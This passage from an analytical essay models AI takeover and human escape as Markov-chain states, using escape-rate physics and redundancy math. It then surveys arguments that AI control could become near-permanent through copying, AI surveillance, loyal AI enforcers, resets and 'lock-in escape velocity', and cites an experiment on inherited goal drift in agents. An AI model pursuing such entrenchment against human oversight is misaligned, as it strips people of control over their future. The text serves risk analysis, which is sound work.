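| 100,000 | 63.2% | 57.2% |
| 1 million | 63.6% | 23.6% |
| 10 million | 66.7% | 1.0% |
| Long-run limit | 100% | 1.0% |

In the absorbing model, the probability of AI control can only rise, although reaching 99% would take about 360 million years. In the metastable model, that probability starts to fall as soon as the takeover rate falls. Each year, about a millionth of the futures under AI control return to human control, and few of those go back to AI control.

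The escape rate μ is the same as in the first example, where it hardly mattered, but the takeover rate λ is much lower. The long-run odds of AI control against human control are λ to μ, which is 1,000 to 1 in the first example and 1 to 100 in the second. Multiplying both rates by ten would not change these odds, but the chain would approach them ten times faster.

So we can't tell what the long-run share is from knowing only that both rates are tiny. In the two-state example that Betz and Le Roux use, the chance of leaving each state is a power of the same small number. If that number is 0.001 and the powers are one and two, the chances are 0.001 and 10⁻⁶, as in the first takeover example, and the chain spends 99.9% of its time in the second state. As the small number shrinks towards zero, both chances do too, and the second state's share rises towards 100%. Both chances also shrink towards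 zero if the powers are swapped or equal, but the second state's share then falls towards zero if they are swapped and stays at 50% if they are equal.

If the takeover rate fell to exactly zero after year 1,000, the order of limits would affect the probability of AI control too. With μ also at zero, both states would be absorbing, and the split of 63% to 37% would last forever. With any positive μ, human control would be the only absorbing state, and the probability of AI control would eventually fall to zero. The permanent split therefore depends on two separate assumptions, that human control becomes perfectly secure and that AI control is perfectly secure too.

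The second example also makes the questionable assumption that people who regain control face the lower takeover rate. That rate might have fallen because of protections that only a civilization without a takeover had managed to build, such as trustworthy AI systems that keep other AI systems in check. People who had just escaped AI control might lack these protections and face the old rate of 0.001 per year for another 1,000 years. About 63% of escapes would then end in a new takeover, and the other 37% would lead to the safer period.

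Because 1,000 years is short compared with a million-year wait, the effect is nearly the same as cutting the escape rate to 37% of its value. The probability of AI control would be about 44% after a million years and 4% after ten million, compared with 24% and 1% in the table. If people who escaped never reached the safer period, the long-run probability of AI control would return to 99.9%, as in the first example. Anyone who adds an arrow from A back to H therefore also has to decide what kind of human control it leads to.

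The calculations so far treat μ as known, but it is uncertain. A commenter on Ismam's post pointed out a related problem with takeover rates. Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk already include uncertainty about the underlying rates, so a model that converts them into single fixed rates overstates how fast risk builds up. A similar problem arises with escape. Suppose someone thinks μ is equally likely to be zero or 10⁻⁶ per year. Ten million years after the takeover rate falls, their probability of AI control should be the average of 66.7% and 1.0%, or about 34%. If they instead put the average escape rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, into the formula, they would get about 2%. This is too low because using the average rate assumes that escape is possible, when they think there is a 50% chance that it isn't.

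### Extinction as a competing exit

In the two-state model, people under AI control survive until they regain power, however long that takes. Adding a third state, extinction (E), means the system can also leave AI control at rate ε, so people may go extinct before they regain power.

The lecture notes *Continuous Time Markov Chains* suggest thinking of such exits as alarm clocks. When the chain enters a state, someone sets one clock for each possible exit, and each goes off after a random time governed by its own rate. The chain follows the first clock to ring and discards the others. At time t, the chance that neither clock has rung is e^(−(μ + ε)t), and the chance that the escape clock rings in the next short interval dt is μ dt. Adding up the product over all possible times gives

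P(return to H before extinction) = μ/(μ + ε).

The probability of each exit is its rate divided by the total exit rate, and the average period of AI control is 1/(μ + ε) years. If the escape rate ε is 10⁻⁶ per year, as before, and the extinction rate μ is 10⁻⁵, people have a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of regaining control before they die out, and AI control lasts about 91,000 years on average.

According to the same notes, how long the chain stays in a state is independent of where it goes next. In the example, the average wait is therefore about 91,000 years whether it ends in escape or in extinction. If escape were the only exit, the mean wait would be a million years. It is shorter here because extinction cuts short most of the futures in which escape would have come late, so the escapes that do happen are mostly early ones. A short average wait among successful escapes therefore would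 not show that escape was likely.

More detailed models of metastable systems lead to the same structure. In *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, Chekroun and Lucarini (2026) study noisy systems like those climate scientists use to understand tipping points. They reduce such a system to a Markov chain between its long-lived states by combining the rate at which it leaves each state with the probabilities of where it goes next.

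Each period of AI control has a 10 in 11 chance of ending in extinction, so humanity, like the patient in the insurance model, eventually dies out however often it recovers. Lecture slides from Dartmouth give the general theorem that a chain of this type ends in an absorbing state with probability 1. As long as λ and ε are above zero, human control and AI control are both transient, so their long-run probabilities are zero. This is true for any value of μ, so once extinction is possible, the long-run probabilities are the same in both models of AI control.

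With a constant takeover rate of 0.001, a small escape rate also makes little difference to the probabilities over a finite period. The chance of extinction by year 100,000 is about 63% whether μ is zero or 10⁻⁶. If ε were far smaller than both λ and μ, the two-state share λ/(λ + μ) would still describe the very long period before extinction well.

### Time spent in each state

When the final state is certain, the time the process spends in each state on the way there is more informative. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* gives the example of a drunk man walking along a street with five corners, numbered 0 to 4. At corners 1, 2 and 3, he goes left or right with equal probability. He stops when he reaches home at corner 0 or the bar at corner 4, and he is bound to reach one eventually. On average, a walk that starts at corner 2 visits that corner twice, counting the start, and corners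 1 and 3 once each, so it takes four steps. The chain's fundamental matrix is a table of these average visit counts, with a row for each starting point and a column for each transient state.

For a chain that can move at any time, the entries are average durations instead of numbers of visits. The average time in a state is the probability of being there at each moment, added up over all moments. To calculate it, one first writes the rates among the transient states as a matrix T:

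| From | To H | To A |
|---|---|---|
| H | −λ | λ |
| A | μ | −(μ + ε) |

The negative entries are the total rates of leaving each state. The probabilities of being in H or A at time t are the entries of e^(Tt), and adding these up over all time gives the matrix (−T)⁻¹. *Joint discrete and continuous matrix distribution modelling* (2022) uses this result, under the name Green matrix, for chains with one absorbing state. The sum is finite only if the chain is sure to be absorbed, an assumption that *Phase-type representations for Strong Stability Preserving Runge–Kutta methods* (2026) makes explicit. For the takeover model, the inverse is simple enough to write out:

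| Starting state | Average total time in H | Average total time in A |
|---|---|---|
| H | (μ + ε)/(λε) | 1/ε |
| A | μ/(λε) | 1/ε |

With the assumed rates of λ = 0.001, μ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁵ per year, a civilization that starts under human control spends on average 1,100 years under human control and 100,000 years under AI control before extinction. Counting the periods of AI control gives the same totals. There are 1.1 of them on average, because 10 in 11 end in extinction. On average, each lasts about 91,000 years and follows 1,000 years of human control.

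The escape rate, μ, does not appear in the column for AI control. Raising μ shortens each period of AI control but makes another period more likely, and the two effects cancel exactly. This is because people in this model can die out only while AI systems are in control, and they spend an average total of 1/ε years under AI control before they do. Escape postpones extinction by adding years of human control between these periods. If people could also die out while humans were in control, the two effects would no longer cancel exactly.

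How many years escape adds depends on the takeover rate that people face afterwards. Starting from AI control, the average total time under human control is μ/(λε):

| Assumed takeover rate after escape | Assumed escape rate | Chance of regaining control before extinction | Average years of human control still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 11 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
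| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 11 | 10 million |

The chance of regaining control is the same in the second and fourth rows, but the average number of years of human control is 100,000 times larger in the fourth. That average does not describe a typical future, because people never regain control in 10 of 11 cases and have it for about 110 million years on average in the remaining one.

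## What sets the escape rate of a metastable state?

The escape rates in the examples so far were assumptions. Physicists and mathematicians have developed a general theory of what sets such rates in chemical reactions, magnets and similar systems. In this theory, "escape" means leaving a state by any exit, and μ is the total escape rate. Escape from AI control would therefore include extinction as well as a return to human control.

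### A ball in a shaken valley

The standard picture is a ball in a valley, with another valley on the far side of a ridge. Random jolts keep moving the ball, and the slope keeps pulling it back. It nearly always stays close to the bottom, but once in a long while enough jolts happen to point the same way, and the ball goes over the ridge. If x is the ball's position, its movement during a very short time dt is

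dx = −V′(x) dt + √(2D) dW.

Here V(x) is the height of the landscape at x, V′(x) is its slope, D is the strength of the noise, and dW is a random jolt drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance dt. The ball has no momentum, as if it were moving through honey.

Kramers' formula, named after the physicist Hendrik Kramers, gives the average time the ball takes to reach the next valley:

mean escape time ≈ [2π / √(V″(a) × |V″(b)|)] × e^(ΔV/D).

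The bottom of the valley is at a and the top of the ridge is at b, so the barrier height ΔV is V(b) − V(a). The curvatures V″(a) and V″(b) measure how sharply the ground bends at those two points. The escape rate μ is 1 divided by the mean escape time. The approximation improves as the noise weakens relative to the barrier. Mathematicians completed a proof for landscapes with more than one dimension only in 2004, as Berglund recounts in *Kramers' law* (2011).

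The ratio of barrier height to noise, ΔV/D, matters most because it is in the exponent. Raising it from 10 to 20 lengthens the mean wait before escape by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. For example, the landscape V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 has valleys at −1 and 1 and a ridge of height 0.25 between them. The curvature is 2 at the bottom of each valley and −1 at the top of the ridge, so the factor in front of the exponential is about 4.4. With D = 0.025, the ratio is 10 and the mean wait is about 98,000 units of time. Halving the noise raises the mean wait to about 2.2 billion units. Making both curvatures four times as large, with the barrier height and noise unchanged, would only cut the wait to a quarter.

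Berglund explains the exponential by treating time as a series of attempts. In each interval of a suitable fixed length, the ball escapes with probability roughly e^(−ΔV/D). If it fails, it almost certainly ends up near the bottom again, so the next attempt has the same chance. The average number of attempts is therefore about e^(ΔV/D), which is 485 million when ΔV/D is 20. Kumar, Pal and Shpielberg (2024), in *Inferring intermediate states by leveraging the many-body Arrhenius law*, put the practical limit on ΔV/D in experiments at around 20, so predictions for much higher barriers rely on the mathematics alone.

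The formula also assumes that the landscape stays fixed. Chekroun and Lucarini distinguish escape over an existing barrier from the case in which outside conditions change until the valley disappears and the ball would roll away even without noise. In their one-dimensional example, the barrier height is proportional to the 3/2 power of the distance from that threshold, while the speed at which the ball recovers from a small push is proportional to the square root. If the distance falls by 37%, the barrier halves. A barrier-to-noise ratio of 20 then becomes 10, which shortens the exponential part of the wait 22,000-fold, but recovery is only about a fifth slower. A state could therefore become far easier to leave while still recovering from small disturbances almost as quickly as before.

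Kramers' formula also assumes that the noise consists of many small jolts. Yuan (2025), in *Lévy noise drives an exponential acceleration in transition rates within metastable systems*, studies noise that includes sudden jumps, like those in financial markets and turbulent fluids. A single jump can carry the ball over the ridge, so the wait can be orders of magnitude shorter than the formula predicts. *Exponential increase of transition rates in metastable systems driven by non-Gaussian noise* (2015) shows that even very rare jumps can abruptly lower the effective barrier. If small jolts alone would give a mean wait of 2.2 billion years, but a shock big enough to clear the ridge arrives on average every 10,000 years, the mean wait is just under 10,000 years. Weakening the small jolts would hardly change it.

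### Why one number can describe a complicated regime

A constant escape rate requires only that the system settles into a steady pattern well before it escapes. It does not require a landscape, which nobody can draw for a civilization. The *quasi-stationary distribution* describes the steady pattern by giving the probability that the system is in each of its internal conditions at a late time, given that it has not yet escaped. An ordinary long-run distribution cannot describe this pattern, because in the long run the system has escaped.

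*Jump Markov models and transition state theory* (Di Gesù, Lelièvre and colleagues, 2016) sets out the properties that make this distribution useful. A system like the ball in the valley has exactly one such distribution, and approaches it from any starting point inside the state, as long as it stays inside. Once there, the system keeps the same distribution until it escapes.

This second property forces the escape time to be exponentially distributed. Let S(t) be the chance that a system that starts in the quasi-stationary distribution is still inside after time t. If it is, its distribution is the same as at the start, so its chance of lasting a further time s is S(s), just as it was at the beginning. The chance of lasting for t + s is therefore

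S(t + s) = S(t) × S(s).

The only decreasing functions with this property have the form S(t) = e^(−μt), so the escape rate is a constant, μ. By the same reasoning, each exit has its own constant rate, as in the three-state model, and μ is the sum of these rates. *Sharp asymptotics of the first exit point density* (2017) states that this description holds "without any approximation" for a system that starts in the quasi-stationary distribution.

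Suppose a regime is always either calm or in crisis, with assumed rates of 0.1 per year for entering a crisis and 1 per year for recovering from one. It can fall only during a crisis, at an assumed rate of 0.01 per year. While the regime survives, the chance that it is in crisis settles at about 9%. The escape rate is therefore 9% of 0.01, or about 0.0009 per year, and the mean wait is about 1,100 years. A regime that began in crisis would face a rate of 0.01 per year at first, but this would drop close to 0.0009 within a few years, after which a modeller could ignore crises and use the single rate.

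Di Gesù and colleagues show that the error from using a constant rate too early shrinks exponentially as the system settles. If AI control took about 10 years to settle and then lasted 10,000 years on average (both figures are assumed), a constant μ would be a good approximation for nearly all of that time.

### Redundant copies

Redundancy is one way to build a very high barrier out of unreliable parts. Suppose an institution runs on N copies of some essential system and collapses only if all of them are down at once. Each copy fails at a rate of 0.1 per year, or once a decade on average. The others rebuild it at a rate of 10 per year, so a rebuild takes about five weeks on average. For now, assume that the copies fail and recover independently.

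A single copy is down for a fraction q = 0.1/(0.1 + 10) of the time, or just under 1%. All N are down together for a fraction q^N. With three copies, that is about one millionth of the time. Each total outage would last a thirtieth of a year on average, because any of three rebuilds would end it. For outages that short to fill a millionth of all time, they must occur about once every 34,000 years. In general,

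mean time between total failures = 1/(10 × N × q^N) years.

Each additional copy multiplies the wait by 50 to 100, so the number of copies plays much the same role as barrier height in Kramers' formula. With ten copies, the wait is about 10^18 years.

*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* applies similar reasoning to archives that keep several copies of their data. Its rough formula gives 100,000 years for the three-copy case above, since it treats the repair periods as overlapping exactly. The paper also covers undetected faults, which the calculation above leaves out. In one example, two mirrored disks last 32 years on average before both copies of some data are lost. Checking the disks for hidden faults three times a year raises this average to about 6,100 years. Redundancy therefore depends on prompt detection as well as repair, because a copy with an undetected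 fault offers no protection.

### The limit set by shared causes

Now suppose that events that destroy all the copies at once occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per year. Such an event could be a war, a flaw in software they all run, or an order from whoever controls them. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) includes this kind of event, known as a lethal shock, among its models of simultaneous failure. The institution can now collapse in two ways, and its total collapse rate is the sum of the two rates.

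| Number of copies | Mean wait, independent failures only | Mean wait with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 510 years | 507 years |
| 3 | 34,000 years | 26,000 years |
| 4 | 2.6 million years | 96,000 years |
| 10 | 10^18 years | 100,000 years |

The wait cannot exceed 100,000 years, however many copies there are. The fourth copy still helps, but later copies add almost nothing. Any claim that redundancy could keep AI institutions going for millions of years therefore depends on how rare the shared causes are.

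The limit depends only on the shared rate, which in this example is one ten-thousandth of each copy's own failure rate. If 1% of each copy's failures were shared instead, the shared rate would be 0.001 per year and the limit would be 1,000 years. Builders would have to make the copies more independent to raise the limit, because adding more copies would not.

One failure can also make the next more likely without directly causing it. The storage paper represents this by dividing the average time to each subsequent failure by some factor. If that factor were 10, the paper's estimate for three copies would fall from 100,000 years to 1,000. In that model, adding copies would still lengthen the wait without limit, but each copy would multiply it by 10 instead of 100. The wait has a ceiling only if some event can cause every copy to fail, including any added later. The paper's examples of shared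 causes include a fast-spreading worm, reliance on a single organization, and the loss of an encryption key that all the copies use.

Ecologists have found the same pattern in animal populations. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) reviews models in which a population dies out through chance births and deaths. If chance affects each animal separately, the mean time to extinction grows exponentially with the size of population that the habitat can support. If the environment varies strongly, with bad years that affect every animal, the mean time grows only as a power of that size. If the bad conditions also last long enough, the mean time no longer depends on size. Even fairly weak environmental noise shortens the mean time exponentially, according to *Population extinction in a fluctuating environment* (2008).

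Current AI systems make correlated errors, even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even after the analysis controlled for shared developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. That measure overstates the similarity, because two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. Wrong answers on a test are also very different from the collapse of an institution. These results cast doubt on the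 assumption of independence but do not show how often a shared cause would make systems fail together.

### Barriers and noise in politics

Applying this theory to a political order would require measuring its barrier and its noise. Physicists can estimate a barrier by changing the temperature, which sets the strength of the noise, and recording how the escape rate responds. Nobody can rerun a government at different noise levels. Even in physics, the barrier may depend on a system's surroundings as much as on its parts. Jacquier and Ruszel studied a magnet on a lattice where a large share of the sites lie at the edge. Holding the edge in the old direction could keep the whole magnet in that direction for a very long time, whereas earlier work with free or favourable edges had found that such magnets settle quickly.

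*Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few attempts to measure a political landscape. It uses yearly data from 1900 to 2021 to place countries on a map, with one axis running from autocracy to democracy and the other reflecting a trade-off between electoral capability and civil liberties. It then measures how long countries stayed near each point. In the early twentieth century, one stable region contained monarchies and colonies. It had dissolved by mid-century, and another formed at the autocratic extreme. Only the democratic region lasted throughout. If stable regions can appear and vanish within decades, a formula that assumes a fixed landscape can't predict waits of thousands of years. The average lengths of stay also exclude stays that were still under way in 2021, so they understate how long the most stable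 regimes last.

Uhlig and colleagues found that the waiting times did not look exponential either, and roughly followed a power law with an exponent near 1. In the simplest version of that law, the chance of lasting more than t years is 1/t. A regime that has lasted 10 years then has an even chance of lasting another 10, and one that has lasted 50 has an even chance of lasting another 50. With a constant μ, a regime's chance of lasting another 10 years would not depend on its age. A single μ would therefore describe the whole group badly. This does not show that each regime's own rate falls over time, because a mixture of fragile and sturdy regimes, each with a constant rate, can produce the same pattern.

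*Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion* (2024) builds a different, curved map from the same source of data and compares how far various kinds of regime move across it. Autocracies that hold elections spread out faster than an ordinary random walk when they are about to break down, while established democracies spread more slowly. A barrier height estimated on one map would have no obvious equivalent on the other.

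Unlike random jolts, people who want to end a regime can plan their attempts. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker choosing between two plans, one with a 30% chance of success and the other with 60%. An attacker who can't learn more picks the better plan and succeeds 60% of the time. One who can find out in advance whether the better plan will work switches to the other if it won't, and succeeds 72% of the time. A patient attacker can also wait for a day when the odds are good. Facing an adversary also changes the best defence. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, find that a defender facing chance events should concentrate resources where they do the most good, but one facing an adversary should spread them to protect the most vulnerable sites.

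The regime can also plan. Rulers who survive a revolt may find out how it was organized and make the next one harder, whereas the ball in the valley faces the same ridge after each failed escape. The escape rate could rise or fall with each attempt, depending on which side learns faster.

Organized opponents may even remove a barrier. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, modelled a population in which people adopt opinions from one another, except for a committed minority who never change their minds. If the minority is below about 10%, the time it needs to win over everyone else grows exponentially with the size of the population, as it would with a barrier. Above 10%, the time grows only with the logarithm of the population, so a population of a billion takes about one and a half times as long as a population of a million.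 The model covers only persuasion, though, and people under AI control might all agree that that control should end but have no means to end it.

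## Could AI control be so secure that escape is practically impossible?

No human government has lasted even ten thousand years, so an escape rate of one in a million per year may look implausibly low. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest argument that such rates are achievable. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove the things that brought down earlier regimes. In their view, an institution could then pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They say little about how likely anyone is to do this.

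### The case for near-perfect stability

To last, an institution has to preserve its goals. The founders of past institutions could leave only written instructions, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that arises from new technology. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind that understands its goals, consult that mind about new cases, and copy it without loss.

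Stored data decays slowly enough for errors to be corrected. In the comments on *AGI and Lock-In*, the forum post that introduced the report, a reader named Trammell asked how much extra storage would keep a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden estimated that a single bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting that long unaided. If a computer keeps five copies of every bit and resets them to the majority value once a day, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance. Keeping all five copies in each of five places would protect against local accidents and bring the total to 25 times the original storage. Trammell wondered whether needing that much storage would weaken an institution against its rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need so much protection, such as the minds of the main decision-makers.

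The institution can protect everything else it needs in the same way. If it spreads its AI systems and supplies across the Earth, only a worldwide event or a deliberate attack can destroy it. Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. They think an AI civilization would be even safer, because the most likely natural disasters threaten people by spreading disease or blocking sunlight and killing crops. AI systems don't catch diseases or need food, and they could run on nuclear power or stored energy.

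Perfect storage does not stop a system's goals from changing as it learns, so the report also proposes defences against drift. For an important or unfamiliar decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also brief several copies differently and have them debate the answer. AI systems with routine jobs could frequently return to a well-tested state, and systems that need long experience could work under supervisors with less experience. A majority vote among many systems would remove drift that is effectively random. As a last resort, the institution could forbid philosophy, or even all technological progress, to keep its systems away from ideas that might change their goals.

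These measures would also deal with succession, which has often changed the direction of authoritarian regimes. Finnveden and colleagues report the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, ageless rulers would gain little time in power unless they also removed the other threats to their rule.

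One of those threats is rebellion. Coups usually need soldiers, police or officials to help, or at least not to intervene. An institution that gave those jobs to loyal AI systems would no longer depend on anyone who might defect. It could also afford to have AI watch everyone else. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall so far that one AI observer per person would use only a small fraction of the economy's output.

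New technology has also undermined old orders, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such disruption would stop once society had invented everything important. Well before then, an institution with enough of a lead could absorb any invention that might help its opponents. Invasion ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century, but it requires an outside power, and a world government would have none on Earth.

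Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and dominance solid. They are less certain about alignment and drift, because they cannot identify every possible source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could give up growth and technological progress for that long. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. These are probabilities that such stability is possible at all, so they cannot be converted into an escape rate.

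They name three exceptions: alien civilizations, which people or AI systems would probably not meet for billions of years; the eventual exhaustion of usable resources; and physical events on the scale of the universe. On shorter timescales, their main doubt about dominance is cybersecurity. A hack that a decentralized world would have survived might cause worldwide damage in a highly centralized one.

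### Which steps apply after a misaligned takeover

This argument is about institutions that people build from aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals its builders intended. Finnveden and colleagues explicitly decline to discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. They say that failing to solve alignment could permanently disempower humans, but their detailed case for permanence covers only aligned AI. Applying it to state A requires extra assumptions.

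Copying, redundancy and freedom from ageing require the fewest assumptions, because any AI system has these advantages by being software. The argument about coups also applies, since a regime of AI systems would have no human soldiers who could change sides.

The defences against drift are harder to transfer. AI systems that had taken over would want successors that shared their goals, a problem their own developers had failed to solve. They could avoid it by relying on exact copies of themselves, but exact copies do not always cooperate. Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human brain might conflict because each would want its own happiness, and AI systems with self-regarding goals could conflict for the same reason. The report also assumes that the institution can take its time, making do with AI at about the human level, studying each system at great expense, and banning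 more capable competitors. An AI regime could do this only after it had secured its position.

The two cases differ most in their starting position. The report starts with an institution that has uncontested military and economic dominance, for example because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. A takeover might produce something much weaker. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers takeovers that leave AI systems without full power and still slightly threatened by people. The escape rate just after such a takeover could be far higher than under an established regime.

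In another respect, state A requires much less than Finnveden and colleagues try to show. They ask whether an institution could keep the same goals for millions of years, whereas AI control continues for as long as people lack power, whatever the ruling systems want. Those systems' goals could change completely every century without people regaining any power. Drift would raise μ only if it led the systems to hand back power or weakened them enough for people to take it. Evidence that AI goals are unstable is therefore weaker evidence that AI control is unstable.

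### Entrenchment that deepens over time

The philosopher William MacAskill extends this argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he looks for events this century that could have gone differently and whose effects would last for much of civilization's future. He accepts that history has constantly changed, but compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but eventually settles in one slot.

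Two mechanisms in the paper are especially relevant to AI control. First, rulers who can design new minds, and perhaps choose children's preferences, could create a population that approves of them. They would not need surveillance if they knew that nobody would ever rebel. Second, even without a single world power, a permanent balance of power could form if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, which MacAskill thinks might happen between star systems. AI takeover itself is a side topic in the paper, but MacAskill observes that AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilization of their own.

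An AI regime would not need perfect security on its first day. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can ensure, with high probability, that they stay in power for 10 years. During those years they find a way to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and suggests that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

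The idea can be put into the terms of the two-state model by letting the escape rate fall over time. Suppose it starts at μ₀ and shrinks exponentially, so that t years after the takeover it is

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−kt).

As with any changing rate, the probability depends on the total, which over all future time is the area under the curve, μ₀/k. The chance that people never escape is therefore

P(never escape) = e^(−μ₀/k).

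Suppose the escape rate starts at μ₀ = 0.01 per year and decays exponentially at k = 0.02 per year, so that it halves about every 35 years. Both values are assumed for illustration. The rate summed over all future time is μ₀/k = 0.5, so the chance of never escaping is e^(−0.5), or about 61%.

| Years since the takeover | Chance of having escaped, constant rate of 0.01 | Chance of having escaped, falling rate |
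|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| 50 | 39.3% | 27.1% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 35.1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 39.3% |

The escape rate in the last column is above zero at every moment, yet most futures never leave AI control. A positive escape rate makes eventual escape certain only if its total over time is infinite, as it is when the rate is constant. This kind of AI control is neither absorbing nor metastable in the ordinary sense, and for the first decade or so it is hard to distinguish from a state with a constant escape rate.

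The chance of never escaping depends on how fast the regime consolidates. It would be about 95% if the escape rate halved every 3.5 years, but less than 1% if the rate halved every 350 years. Because the rate falls over time, escapes are concentrated in the early years. In the main example, about 70% of the escapes that ever happen occur in the first 50 years.

MacAskill's numbers do not quite guarantee permanence. Suppose the leaders have a 95% chance of getting through each stage, and each stage lasts twice as long as the one before. Their chance of still being in power is about 42% after 17 stages, when a million years have passed, and 15% after 37 stages, when a trillion have. It tends to zero as the stages continue. For the regime to have a chance of lasting forever, the chance of failure per stage has to shrink as well. If it halved each time, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime would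 have about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) show in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that, in general, if the risk per unit of time falls in proportion to t^(−α), the total risk is finite only when α is greater than 1. If each stage lasts twice as long as the one before and has the same chance of failure, α equals 1. In this borderline case, the total risk still grows without limit, but so slowly that the regime could outlast the Earth.

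Entrenchment could also happen in one step. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state will enter one eventually. A new AI regime might become fully secure in this way, or people might escape first. If the yearly chances were, for illustration, 0.02 for full security and 0.01 for escape, the regime would become secure first in two thirds of cases.

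All of these versions assume that the rulers keep trying to stay in power. Jacob Watts, commenting on MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), which restates the idea, pointed out that the example of a government assumes the rulers' motives stay the same. MacAskill expects rulers to keep trying because power helps with almost any aim, so leaders who have secured ten years have the same reason to secure the next twenty. This seems at least as true of AI systems that have already taken power against people's wishes, though the argument is less convincing if their goals change as they learn.

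### Drift, rivalry and shared shocks

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that immortality alone produces neither stable values nor a takeover. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change a great deal. Software never ages, yet it "consistently rots". Finnveden and colleagues could reply that none of these organizations keeps a working copy of its founders and restores it when something looks wrong. Hanson's doubts about takeover concern the scenario in which a single AI system rapidly overtakes all of humanity, so they are mainly a reason to assume a lower takeover rate. They are also relevant to escape, because a slower transition would probably leave many AI systems competing with one another.

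Restoring an old copy helps only if somebody notices the problem. In the comments on *AGI and Lock-In*, Wei Dai described a civilization devoted to maximizing pleasure, in which an AI system discovers an apparently more efficient way to produce it. The argument for the new method is wrong, but all the civilization's AI systems accept it because they share a flaw in reasoning, and they end up pursuing something other than pleasure. Dai doubted that any filter could block every argument of this kind. Finnveden agreed that the problem would remain for a civilization that kept thinking about its values, but said that one that wanted stability above all could confine most of its systems to narrow jobs and keep all of them from doing anything like philosophy. Finnveden called this a bad idea. Dai answered that technological progress often raises philosophical questions, and that the downsides of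 lock-in matter more than whether it is feasible.

*Survival Strategies* (2008), a theoretical paper on what it would take to survive forever, argues that a species can survive by being numerous, but a single civilization or individual has to survive by being intelligent. This strategy runs into problems when the survivor can modify itself.

Experiments with current models give some idea of how drift might spread. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), language models had to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. Most leading models kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted, and could see its past actions, they often adopted its drift. A supervisor that reads a system's history before judging it could pick up drift in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues anticipate this risk and suggest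 that unaffected testers could raise the alarm and reset the others.

That remedy depends on the testers differing from one another. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work for long periods, describes a mathematical model in which agents assigned different roles end up acting almost identically, because habits from training outweigh their role instructions. If ruling AI systems behaved like this, a majority vote among them would add little security. Resets could make matters worse, since restoring every system to the same tested state also restores any flaw in that state. Today's AI models are weak evidence about systems capable of ruling the world, which would have had far more opportunity to study their own weaknesses.

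Conflict between AI systems can also end a regime. A reader of *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the 2025 paper, asked whether several long-lived AI institutions with opposing values might fight until one destroyed the others, in a form of natural selection. Military competition is probably the hardest of the old sources of change to remove, because better technology strengthens attackers as well as defenders. MacAskill would answer that one power might win outright or that defence might become permanently easier. If neither happened, competition could still predictably pass power to whichever systems expanded and fought most effectively. People would be unlikely to gain power this way, and would benefit from such conflicts mainly if a faction found them useful as allies.

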